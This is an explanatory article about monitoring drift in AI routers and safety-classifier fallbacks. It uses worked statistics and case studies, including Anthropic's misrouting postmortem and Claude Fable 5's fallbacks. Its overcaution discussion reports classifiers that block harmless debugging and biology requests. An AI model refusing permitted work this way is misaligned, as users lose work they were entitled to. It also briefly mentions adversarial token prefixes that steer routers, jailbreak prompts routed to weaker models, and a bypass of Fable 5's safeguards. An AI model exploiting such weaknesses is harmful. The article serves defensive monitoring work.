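# Detecting drift in the routing behaviour of deployed AI systems, and setting the thresholds that trigger re-evaluation

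## What a router does and how its behaviour can go wrong unnoticed

A router is the part of an AI system that assigns each incoming case to one of a fixed set of destinations, called routes. It may be a trained model, a small classifier or a handwritten rule. Routes differ in price and ability. A large language model costs more per answer than a small one, and a human specialist usually costs more than either. Companies use routers to avoid paying for the best route when a cheaper one would do, and to avoid the bad answers they would get by sending hard cases to the cheapest one.

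Take a support desk that receives 10,000 customer requests a day. Its router sends about 9,000 of them to an automated assistant and escalates the other 1,000 to human staff. The fraction of cases that go to a given route in a given period is the route share, so the desk's human route has a share of 10%. When the desk opened, its operators read a sample of the assistant's answers, checked which requests should have gone to a person, and judged the result acceptable. The routing data from that period is the baseline with which they compare later data. Drift is a lasting departure from the baseline, either in the routing or in its consequences. A rise to 1,080 escalations a day would be drift if it lasted three months, but not if it happened only on one busy Monday.

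Drift is easy to overlook because hardly anyone sees the routing decisions themselves. A customer whose request should have reached a person still gets an answer from the assistant, usually a fluent one, and cannot compare it with the answer a person would have given. The human staff see only the cases sent to them. A router can therefore misroute cases for weeks while the usual service measures, such as speed, uptime and error codes, look normal.

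### A score and a cut-off

Most routers compute a number for each case and compare it with a cut-off. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys dozens of methods for choosing among language models, and many of them follow this pattern. RouteLLM, for example, estimates the probability that a strong model would give a better answer than a weak one. FrugalGPT tries one model, scores the reliability of its answer, and passes the query to the next model if the score is too low. Some routers instead sort queries into clusters and give each cluster its own model, but clusters also have boundaries, and a query near a boundary can end up on either side.

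LiteLLM's *Auto Routing* documents a gateway feature that classifies each request and sends it to a tier of models. In a sample LiteLLM configuration, the score gives code a weight of 0.30, technical terms and signs of reasoning 0.25 each, and length 0.10. A score of 0.15 separates simple requests from medium ones, 0.35 separates medium from complex, and the reasoning tier starts at 0.60. Requests that score 0.34 and 0.36 may be almost identical, but they go to different tiers.

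This is why a small shift in scores can change where many cases are sent. Suppose the support desk's router scores how badly each request needs a person, the scores follow a bell curve, and 10% of requests score above the cut-off. If every score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average), each score changes only slightly, but the share above the cut-off grows to 11.9%, and the staff receive about 190 more requests a day. If the scores rise by a quarter of a standard deviation, the share reaches 15.1%, and the staff receive about 50% more requests than before the shift.

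Near-ties cause a similar problem in routers that predict a score for each candidate model and then pick one. Moslem and Kelleher describe work by Lai and Ye, who found that such routers choose the most expensive model too often as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do. Lai and Ye call this routing collapse and attribute it to a mismatch between training, where the router learns to predict scores, and use, where the decision depends on which score is higher. When two scores are nearly equal, a small error in either can reverse the decision.

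The score and the cut-off can also go wrong separately. A router may separate hard cases from easy ones well but have a badly placed cut-off, or it may apply a sensible cut-off to a score that separates them poorly. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* gives an example of a poor score. It compares a rule-based complexity router with a semantic router, which matches requests by meaning, and with a control that shuffled the assignments at the same cost. At savings of about 58%, the semantic router got 82 of 90 exact-match answers right and the rule-based one got 71. Only the semantic router did significantly better than the shuffled control. An operator who monitored only spending or route shares could not have distinguished the rule-based router from that control.

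### The main kinds of router in 2026

In ticket and case triage, the simplest kind of routing, a classifier reads a support ticket, an insurance claim or a bug report and puts it in a queue. Mistakes tend to surface because the team that receives a misrouted ticket notices and forwards it.

Other routers, including the support desk's, decide whether a machine may finish a case without a person. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement to developers whose AI agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. The software should deny unauthorised actions, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval, and "fail closed", meaning that nothing goes ahead if no review is available. With this kind of router, needless escalations are easier to notice than missed ones, because the person who receives a needless escalation can complain about it, whereas a case that should have gone to a person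 and did not may leave no trace.

A third use, which has the largest research literature, is choosing among language models according to the difficulty of the request. The network company Cloudflare announced one such service on 30 September in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). A classifier rates the complexity of each request, and the service picks a model by weighing expected quality against cost. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points lower than that of Claude Opus 5.5, a strong Anthropic model, at a third of the cost. Practitioners have asked how accurate the stakes rating remains over a long agent session, where a short, harmless-looking instruction may be one step in a serious task.

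Companies sometimes withdraw such routers. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The Decoder reported that in December OpenAI removed it for free users and those on the $5 subscription, who now got the fastest and cheapest model by default.

Safety classifiers are routers too when they pass a request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, the request goes to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI does something similar for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It says in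 *Cyber Safety* that it expects to affect only a very small portion of traffic and is still calibrating its classifiers.

Anthropic's published figure needs two qualifications, which apply to route shares in general. First, it depends on the traffic. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. The classifiers were the same as in ordinary sessions, so the difference came from the requests. Second, the figure counts sessions, and a session can contain one request or hundreds. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that after a switch the conversation stays on the second model until the user changes back, so one flagged message can decide the route of many later ones. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so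 text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

### How routers fail after deployment

A router that passed its tests can fail later even if nobody changes it. Developers train most routers on a fixed sample of queries, and accuracy can drop when real queries stop resembling that sample, a failure Moslem and Kelleher call distribution shift. If the support desk's company launches a new product, customers will ask about things that appear nowhere in the router's training data, and the scores for those requests may be close to arbitrary. Moslem and Kelleher found few methods whose developers had tested them under such conditions. Dann and colleagues proved a limit on how much a router loses when the mix of topics changes, but their guarantee covers only new mixtures of topics from the training data, so it would not help with the new product.

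The models behind the routes also change. Operators add and remove them, and providers update them, sometimes under the same name. A router trained on the old pool keeps sending cases according to what the models used to be able to do. Suppose the support desk swaps its assistant for a much better one. The router still escalates 1,000 requests a day and the route share has not changed, but much of the human work is now unnecessary. If the assistant gets worse, the share also stays the same, and customers get bad answers. Some newer methods, such as UniRoute, reduce the problem by testing each new model on a set of representative queries and routing by the results, without retraining the router. Others keep learning from user feedback while in service, which helps them adapt but soon changes the routing rule from the one the operators evaluated.

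Moslem and Kelleher add that the two kinds of routing error are not equally serious. Sending an easy query to a strong model wastes some money and time, while sending a hard one to a weak model risks a wrong answer. Most of the methods in the survey combine both errors into a single score, which cannot show which kind a router is making. A route share has the same weakness. If the support desk's router starts sending 50 difficult requests a day to the assistant and 50 trivial ones to the staff, the share is still exactly 10%. Misrouting can also create safety risks. The survey cites a benchmark by Kassem and colleagues in which some routers sent jailbreaking attempts, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, to weaker and less safe models.

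Attackers can also manipulate a router deliberately. Shafran and colleagues, also in the survey, showed that a short string of odd tokens at the start of a query can make a router choose the expensive model, whatever the query is about. On a dashboard, this would look like a rise in difficult questions.

### Noise, thresholds and alarms

Anyone monitoring a route share has to distinguish changes like these from chance. Even if nothing about the support desk changes, it will not escalate exactly 1,000 requests every day. If each request independently has a 10% chance of escalation, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so it will fall between 940 and 1,060 on about 95 days in 100. This variation, called sampling noise, matters more when the counts are small. In an hour with 400 requests, the share can easily vary between 7% and 13%.

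A monitor therefore needs a threshold, the value of the monitoring statistic at which it raises an alarm. Suppose the operators set it at 90 escalations above or below 1,000. An alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm, and with this threshold sampling noise alone will cause one about once a year. If the true share rises to 10.5%, or 1,050 escalations a day, the count will pass 1,090 on only about one day in ten. On the other nine, the monitor raises no alarm despite the change, which is called a missed change. The probability that a monitor catches a change of a given size is its statistical power, here about 10% per daily check. The time between the change and the alarm is the detection delay, here about ten days on average. If the share rises to 11%, the power is above 60% and the alarm usually comes within a day or two.

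The operators could tighten the threshold to 60. The power to detect the rise to 10.5% would then increase to about 37% and the average delay would fall below three days, but false alarms would come about every three weeks. Which setting is better depends on how serious a late alarm is compared with a false one.

False alarms are easy to confuse with false positives. In describing its work on Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic uses "false positive" for a classifier that fires on content outside its intended scope, and "false negative" for one that misses content inside it. Both are errors the router makes on single cases, whereas a false alarm occurs when the monitor wrongly signals that the router's behaviour has changed. A router can produce many false positives at a steady rate without triggering a monitor that looks for change.

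An alarm also shows only that something has probably changed, not that the routing has become worse. Finding out whether the decisions are still good enough takes a re-evaluation, in which somebody collects cases, works out where they should have gone and compares that with where the router sent them. For the support desk, this might take several people several days, so the operators will not want to do it for every alarm.

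### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Some routing failures are easy to notice. GPT-5's router broke down on the day the model came out in August 2025, and some Reddit users soon described GPT-5 as worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o. AINews quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the autoswitcher was out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Altman added that the company was adjusting the router's decision boundary. By 12 August, Fortune (2025) had reported that OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for pro users and said it had fixed the routing.

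That same month Anthropic had a routing failure that took much longer to find, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in detail. The router chose among groups of servers, not among models. On 5 August it began to misroute some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, sending them to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens, which allows extremely long inputs. The answers to these requests were worse. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

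The misrouting stayed at a low level for more than three weeks. Then, on 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing (the spreading of work across machines), and this unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud platforms that also offer Claude, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

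The share of users affected was far larger than the share of requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If every request had an independent 0.8% risk of being misrouted, a user who sent 50 requests would have a one-in-three chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. The risks were not independent, though, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server was likely to answer the follow-ups. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual, and Anthropic received contradictory reports.

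Two unrelated bugs made this worse. On 25 August a misconfiguration began corrupting some outputs, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. Around the same date, new code for selecting tokens exposed a hidden compiler fault. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and together they looked like random degradation.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and its engineers made spot checks and tried out changes on small groups first. The company gives several reasons why these checks failed. Its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. They were also too noisy, which a rough calculation makes plausible. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score of 80% has sampling noise of about 1.3 percentage points.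 If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and every one of them failed, the score would drop by less than that. Privacy controls kept engineers from looking at most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints had been coming in since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell them from the normal variation in user feedback. When negative reports spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

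Anthropic began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the bug appeared, and deployed a routing fix on 4 September. The fix reached all of its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, but had yet to reach Bedrock when the postmortem came out.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between a working and a broken system, and it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where such faults occur. It also promised better tools for investigating user complaints while protecting privacy, and asked users to keep sending complaints. These measures mostly concern the quality of answers, and a simpler check on the routing might have caught the fault sooner. The number of short requests reaching long-context servers should be close to zero, so a jump to 0.8% of traffic (80 requests a day at the support desk) would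 have stood out in that count long before it was visible in any benchmark score.

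## Three reasons why a route share changes

The number of short requests reaching long-context servers is easy to monitor because its normal value is close to zero. Most route shares have no such obvious normal value. The support desk's 10% share depends on both the mix of questions its customers ask and how its router handles each kind. If the share rises to 15%, the operators need to know whether the questions or the router's behaviour changed. Hiring more staff makes sense if customers have begun to ask harder questions, but not if a faulty update has made the router escalate simple ones, because the extra staff would only hide the fault.

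To define the possibilities exactly, divide the requests into kinds, such as refund questions and login questions. Three numbers describe each kind:

- p, the fraction of all requests that are of this kind;
- r, the fraction of this kind that the router escalates;
- q, the fraction of this kind that a person ought to handle.

The route share is the sum of p × r over all kinds.

A traffic change is a change in p while r stays the same for every kind. For example, refund questions become more common after Christmas, but the router treats each one as before. A rule change is a change in r, which means the router sends the same case somewhere else. It may be intended, as when operators lower the cut-off, or unintended, as when the ticket software starts truncating long messages before the router reads them. An outcome change is a change in q. For example, if the assistant gets worse at refunds,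 a refund question that it used to handle well should now go to a person.

An outcome change can move the share only indirectly, because q does not appear in the formula for the share. For example, customers who get a wrong answer about a refund may write again, which changes the traffic, or operators may notice the complaints and lower the cut-off, which changes the rule. By the time the share moves, the outcome change looks like a traffic or rule change, and customers have been getting bad answers for a while.

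### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Machine-learning researchers have their own terms for changes of this sort. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the right answer for a given input stays the same. Label shift means that some right answers become more or less common while the kinds of input that have each answer stay the same. Concept drift, in its narrow sense, means that the right answer for a given input changes. Some researchers also use it loosely for any change in the data over time.

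Covariate shift and label shift are both traffic changes. Under covariate shift, for example, more customers ask about refunds, while refund questions need a person as often as before. Under label shift, more customers have problems that need a person, and they describe those problems in the same words as before. The two can look alike on a dashboard, but usually only one can hold exactly. Suppose that one request in 16 needs a person, and that the phrase "my payment failed" appears in 4% of those requests and 2% of the others. Then about 12% of requests with that phrase need a person. If a fault in the payment system doubles the share of requests that need a person to one in eight, and nobody's wording changes, that figure rises to about 22%, so the label shift is not also a covariate shift.

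This looks like concept drift to anyone who reads only the text, because messages with the same wording now need a person more often. If a case includes the state of the customer's account, this is a traffic change, because more cases of a bad kind have arrived. If a case includes only the text, it is an outcome change, because the right route for that text has changed. Operators should decide what counts as a case before they start monitoring. In practice, the answer depends on what the router can read, since it needs access to payment records to tell the two kinds of failed payment apart.

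None of the three terms covers a rule change. A rule change alters what the router does, while concept drift alters the right answer, which doesn't depend on the router. Most research on drift studies a fixed model in a changing world, so it rarely needs a term for changes in the model, but operators retrain deployed routers, move their cut-offs and replace the models inside them. Many tools sold as "concept drift detectors" track how often a model's decisions turn out to be wrong, and errors can rise after either a rule change or an outcome change. A tool that monitors only incoming requests will miss both.

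### Splitting the change into a traffic part and a rule part

Demographers have long had a similar problem. A town with many pensioners can have a higher death rate than a younger town even if its people are healthier at every age. Evelyn Kitagawa's *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955) showed how to split such a difference into one part due to the make-up of the population and another due to the rates within each group. The same method works for a route share, with kinds of request in place of age groups and escalations in place of deaths.

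Write p₀ and r₀ for the baseline and p₁ and r₁ for the present. The change in the share is Σp₁r₁ − Σp₀r₀, where Σ means the sum over all kinds. Now subtract and add Σp₁r₀, the share that the old rule would have produced on the new traffic. The change then falls into two parts:

- traffic part = Σ(p₁ − p₀)r₀
- rule part = Σp₁(r₁ − r₀)

At the support desk, 80% of requests concern customers' accounts, and the router escalates 5% of these. The other 20% are technical, and it escalates 30% of those, so the escalated share of all requests is 10%. If technical requests grow to 40% of the traffic and the router doesn't change, the escalated share rises to 15%. If an update then lowers the escalation rate for technical requests from 30% to 17.5%, the share returns to 10%.

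| Escalated per day | Baseline | New traffic, old rule | New traffic, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account requests | 400 of 8,000 | 300 of 6,000 | 300 of 6,000 |
| Technical requests | 600 of 2,000 | 1,200 of 4,000 | 700 of 4,000 |
| All requests | 1,000 (10%) | 1,500 (15%) | 1,000 (10%) |

A monitor on the total would raise no alarm, even though 500 technical customers a day now get the assistant instead of a person because of the new rule. The formulas give a traffic part of +5 percentage points and a rule part of −5. Operators could also detect the change from the technical rate alone, which falls by 12.5 points. With 4,000 technical requests a day, sampling noise in that rate is well under one point, so the fall would be clear within a day.

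The sizes of the two parts depend on the order of substitution. The calculation above changes the traffic first and the rule second. In the other order, the new rule first applies to the old traffic, where technical requests are only 20% of the total, and lowers the share by 2.5 points. The new traffic then raises it by 2.5. The results differ by 2.5 points, or 250 requests a day, which is the effect of the lower rate on the 2,000 additional technical requests. This difference arises only because both changes happened. Kitagawa averaged the two orders, which gives +3.75 and −3.75 here. When operators know from their records which change came first, they can follow the actual order. Otherwise, reporting both results is safer, because even the sign can differ. If the update had cut the technical rate to 3%, below the rate for account requests, the traffic part would be +5 points with the traffic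 changed first and −0.4 with the rule changed first.

The choice of segments matters more. For example, suppose half the technical requests are setup questions, which the router escalates at 10%, and half are outage reports, which it escalates at 50%. One week, outage reports grow to three quarters of the technical requests, and nothing else changes. The technical rate rises from 30% to 40%, and the total share rises from 10% to 12%. If the only segments are account and technical, the whole increase is wrongly counted as a rule change, whereas using account, setup and outage as three segments shows that it is a traffic change. Any shift in the mix within a segment produces this error.

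Finer segments reduce the error but add noise. If the desk divided its traffic into 200 equal kinds, each would have 50 requests a day and about five escalations, with a standard deviation of about two. The operators would have to pool weeks of data to get a usable rate for each kind. New kinds of request, such as questions about a product launched last week, have no baseline rate r₀, so the formulas cannot assign their effect to either part, and it is best to list them separately.

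The labels that define the segments should also come from a source other than the router. Some routers first classify the topic of a request and then choose a route by topic. If an update makes such a router label some outage reports as account questions, its logs will show fewer technical requests, and the split will wrongly attribute the change to what customers are asking. Product codes, the web page from which the customer wrote, or a separate classifier that stays fixed would be better sources. Repeatedly sending the same inputs through the router is a more direct way to find a rule change, and it needs no segments.

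### From a route share to the number of cases that need a person

The split does not show whether the escalations were needed. To find that out directly, people have to judge a sample of requests, which is slow. But if the operators know the router's error rates, they can estimate from the share alone how many requests need a person.

When they evaluated the router, they found that it escalated 85% of the requests that needed a person and 5% of the simple ones, which did not. If a fraction n of all requests needs a person, the share must be

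share = 0.85n + 0.05(1 − n),

and therefore

n = (share − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05).

If the share grows by half, from 10% to 15%, the implied proportion of requests that need a person doubles, from 6.25% to 12.5%.

| Requests per day | Share 10% | Share 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Need a person | 625 | 1,250 |
| Need a person and reach one | 531 | 1,062 |
| Need a person but get the assistant | 94 | 188 |
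| Simple but escalated anyway | 469 | 438 |

The router has not changed, but twice as many customers who need a person now fail to reach one. The staff may think the router has improved, because only 29% of the requests that reach them are needless, down from 47% at the baseline.

Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola generalised this method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) and called it black-box shift estimation. With several classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each output for each true class. The operator measures this table on labelled baseline data, counts the model's outputs on new data, and solves a set of linear equations for the new class frequencies. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, and the model can be quite inaccurate as long as the equations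 have a single solution. With two routes, they do if the two escalation rates, here 85% and 5%, differ.

The two escalation rates should differ by a good margin, though, because the formula divides by their difference. An error of one point in the share becomes an error of 1.25 points in the estimate for the support desk, but 3.3 points for a weak router that escalates 40% of the requests that need a person and 10% of the simple ones. Errors in the table also affect the estimate. If the operators checked only 400 simple requests, their figure of 5% for the escalation rate of simple requests has a standard error of about one point. If the true rate is 6%, a share of 10% implies that about 5.1% of requests need a person, not 6.25%. Such an error affects estimates of the change less than estimates of the level. With either rate, a rise in the share from 10% to 15% means that the proportion of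 requests that need a person has risen by about 6.3 percentage points.

All of this assumes label shift. Both the requests that need a person and the simple ones must look as they did at the baseline, and the router must treat them as before, so that the rates of 85% and 5% still hold. The desk's move towards technical requests may or may not satisfy this assumption. If every request that needs a person is technical, and the router escalates 5% of simple requests whether they are technical or not, the table remains valid and the need has doubled. But the router may escalate simple technical requests more often than simple account requests because they contain error codes, in which case more technical traffic raises the 5% rate. If that rate rises to 10.3%, the share reaches 15% with no change in how many customers need a person, and the formula wrongly gives a doubling. A rule change that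 makes the router escalate more simple requests has the same effect.

The formula returns a plausible answer for any share between 5% and 85%, whether or not its assumption holds, so only a share outside that range is a warning of the mistake. A share of 4%, for instance, would imply that a negative number of customers need a person. Routers with more outputs allow a partial check, because some combinations of output shares fit no mix of the baseline classes. Otherwise the operators have to judge a fresh sample of requests to see whether the error rates have changed.

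### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to make these distinctions from published figures. Anthropic uses the term "fallback" for cases where the model's safety classifiers hand a request to an Opus model. At launch, the company put fallbacks at under 5% of sessions, but other testers soon got quite different numbers.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release and recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Most were on science questions. *Claude Fable 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of only 2% on GDPval-AA, the company's benchmark of office work. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks for AI agents, found that the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*).

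| Traffic | Unit | Share affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Sessions | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Tasks | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |

All of these figures predate Anthropic's first announced update to the classifiers, so a rule change is unlikely to explain the differences between them. The differences come from the traffic and the units.

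Traffic strongly affects the overall share because the classifiers treat topics so differently. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When the rate is near 100% for a few topics and near zero for the rest, the overall share roughly equals the fraction of traffic on those topics. For ordinary use, this implies that sessions with a biology question made up at most slightly more than 5% of the total.

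Results are very different on benchmarks that concentrate on those topics. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5 and two Opus models on eight biomedical benchmarks. The other three refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text benchmarks. Fable 5 refused so many that it came last of the four in raw accuracy on every benchmark where refusals were more than negligible. It came first when the refused questions were excluded. The refused questions were not all hard, which suggests that the classifiers responded more to topic than to difficulty.

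An average can hide this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with the answers of the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The two scores were 75.14% and 74.92% on Vals AI's overall index, but 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap of about 38 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the benchmark.

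The units are harder to reconcile. Suppose one day has 100 sessions with 1,000 messages in total. In four sessions of 50 messages each, the classifier fires on the eleventh message, and nobody switches back from the weaker model. Then 4% of sessions had a fallback, the weaker model answered 16% of messages, and the classifier fired on 0.4% of messages. The message figures would rise if conversations became longer, even if the share of flagged sessions stayed the same.

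Each task in Agents' Last Exam takes the agent many steps, any of which can set off a classifier, and some tasks switched to Opus 4.8 halfway through. The rate was 35%, compared with 2% for GDPval-AA, which also consists of agentic work, so length alone does not explain the difference. The topics probably account for much of it, since many of the flagged tasks in Agents' Last Exam were scientific.

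Even the figures for that one benchmark are not quite consistent. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted, with a combined rate of 22.0%. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the combined rate would be 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators counted different sets of tasks for different figures, but this can't be confirmed from the published numbers.

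Whether a flagged request becomes a fallback also depends on how the customer connects to the model. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to the Opus model automatically. At launch, the programming interface refused them by default, and developers had to turn the fallback on. A company that did so would have seen its fallback share rise immediately from zero and its refusals fall by the same amount, even though its traffic and the classifiers had not changed. Logging can also hide fallbacks. Claude Code recorded them in a separate log event, so a monitor that read only the answers would have counted none.

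An outsider also cannot use black-box shift estimation to learn how many users make dangerous requests. Anthropic has not published the error rates that the formula needs, and small errors in them would ruin the result. If the classifiers catch 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flag 4.5% of harmless ones, a fallback share of 4.6% implies that about one session in 1,000 is dangerous. If they wrongly flag 4.6% of harmless sessions, the same share implies that none are dangerous. When almost every flagged session is a false positive, the share contains hardly any information about the dangerous ones.

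### Two updates to the classifiers

Anthropic first announced a change to the rule at the end of June. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software vulnerabilities. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

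Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports how this affected the model's results on Mercor's own benchmarks. Fable 5 solved 54.8% of software engineering tasks on the first attempt, down about ten points from June. Almost all of the loss came from debugging tasks based on production data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score fell by only two points on tasks that involved connecting systems, and barely changed on professional-services work, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor ran the same benchmarks both times, so a change in traffic cannot explain the drop. The drop was mostly in debugging, which matches the side effect that Anthropic described.

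These figures are scores, not fallback rates. A task diverted to Opus 4.8 lowers the score only if Opus fails where Fable 5 would have succeeded. So if the classifier caused the entire 19-point loss in debugging, it must have diverted at least about 19% of those tasks, and probably considerably more.

The second update, on 7 August, went in the other direction, reducing biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. Requests to Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms are now interrupted far less often, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

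That fall is in one segment, so its effect on the total depends on the segment's size. In a health app where biology causes 80% of fallbacks, an 85% reduction would cut the total by 68%. In a coding tool where biology causes 10%, the total would fall by 8.5%, which is easy to mistake for noise. An operator who built a product on Fable 5 would need to know the product's mix of topics to predict how the update would change its route share.

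Users also respond to a change in the rule. Biologists who gave up on Fable 5 in June may come back once it answers them. Suppose biology makes up 3% of a product's requests and 90% of these fall back, adding 2.7 percentage points to the total share. After an 85% reduction in fallbacks, the contribution is 0.4 points, but if biology traffic then doubles, it rises to 0.8. Kitagawa's formulas would attribute the additional 0.4 points to traffic, or divide them between traffic and rule, even though the update caused the whole increase. The split cannot show why traffic changed.

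The model behind the biology fallback also changed between June and August, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. In June, Fable 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. For a harmless request on an average topic, a fallback to Opus 5 may therefore reduce quality little or not at all, though Anthropic says Opus 5 is weaker in biology. Counting fallbacks would not detect this outcome change.

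The September figures come from a test of a newer model, Fable 5.1, in which the fallback models produced about 4% of all output tokens. The 8% from June is a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show whether fallbacks became rarer. Science questions caused most of the fallbacks in June and often need fewer tokens than agentic work, so 8% of tasks could easily have been 4% of tokens. The classifiers had also changed at least twice in the meantime, and several of the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis used had new versions. A valid comparison would require running both models on the same tasks and counting fallbacks in the same unit.

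## Measuring a change in route shares from live traffic

Operators who monitor their own router have better data than outsiders who compare published figures, because they can log the route of every case. They still need to measure how far recent routing has moved from the baseline. The simplest measure is the difference in share. If the support desk's share rises from 10% to 15%, the difference is five percentage points.

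With two routes, this number describes the change completely, because one route loses whatever the other gains. With ten routes there are ten differences, and operators usually want to combine them into one number. The table applies the common measures to the desk's rise, with 10,000 recent cases. In the formulas, b is a route's share at the baseline, s is its share now, n is the number of recent cases, and Σ means the sum over all routes.

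| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in share | s − b | 0.05 |
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ abs(s − b) | 0.05 |
| Chi-square statistic | n Σ (s − b)² / b | 278 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ Σ s ln(s/a) + ½ Σ b ln(b/a), with a = (s + b)/2 | 0.0029 |
| Population stability index (PSI) | Σ (s − b) ln(s/b) | 0.023 |

Total variation distance is the smallest fraction of cases that would have to change route to turn the old shares into the new ones. Subtracting it from 1 gives the overlap between the two distributions, which is 95% here. In *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (2023), which covers methods from banking, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues recommend the overlap because people without statistical training can understand it.

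The chi-square statistic grows with the number of cases, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The same rise from 10% to 15% in a sample of 100 requests gives only 2.8, which chance alone would exceed about one time in ten, while a value of 278 is practically impossible by chance.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and PSI both use the logarithm of a ratio, so they give more weight to changes in rare routes. A rise from 1% to 2% produces a PSI about 18 times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%. PSI becomes infinite if a route has no cases in one of the two periods, as happens when the desk opens a new specialist route. Software usually avoids this by replacing the baseline share of zero with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. If the new route receives 1% of requests, it adds 0.046 to PSI when the substitute is one in 10,000, and 0.092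 when it is one in a million. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, say that it is more stable but less sensitive as a result.

For small changes in established routes, PSI, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the chi-square statistic differ mostly in scale. PSI is about eight times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and PSI multiplied by the sample size n is close to the chi-square statistic. An operator who sets a suitable threshold for each measure will get nearly the same alarms from all three.

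### Why scores can move before shares

Operators can also monitor the scores the router uses to choose a route. The usual measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any score, between the fraction of baseline cases below that score and the fraction of recent cases below it.

The distribution of scores can change before any cases cross the cut-off, which is the only way a route's share changes. Suppose the ticket software starts adding a line of error text to 500 requests a day, which raises their scores from near the bottom to just below the cut-off. The desk still escalates 10%, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is about 0.05. With 10,000 recent and 300,000 baseline cases, the distance would exceed 0.017 by chance only 1% of the time. The operators would learn that another small rise in these scores could send 500 more requests a day to the staff.

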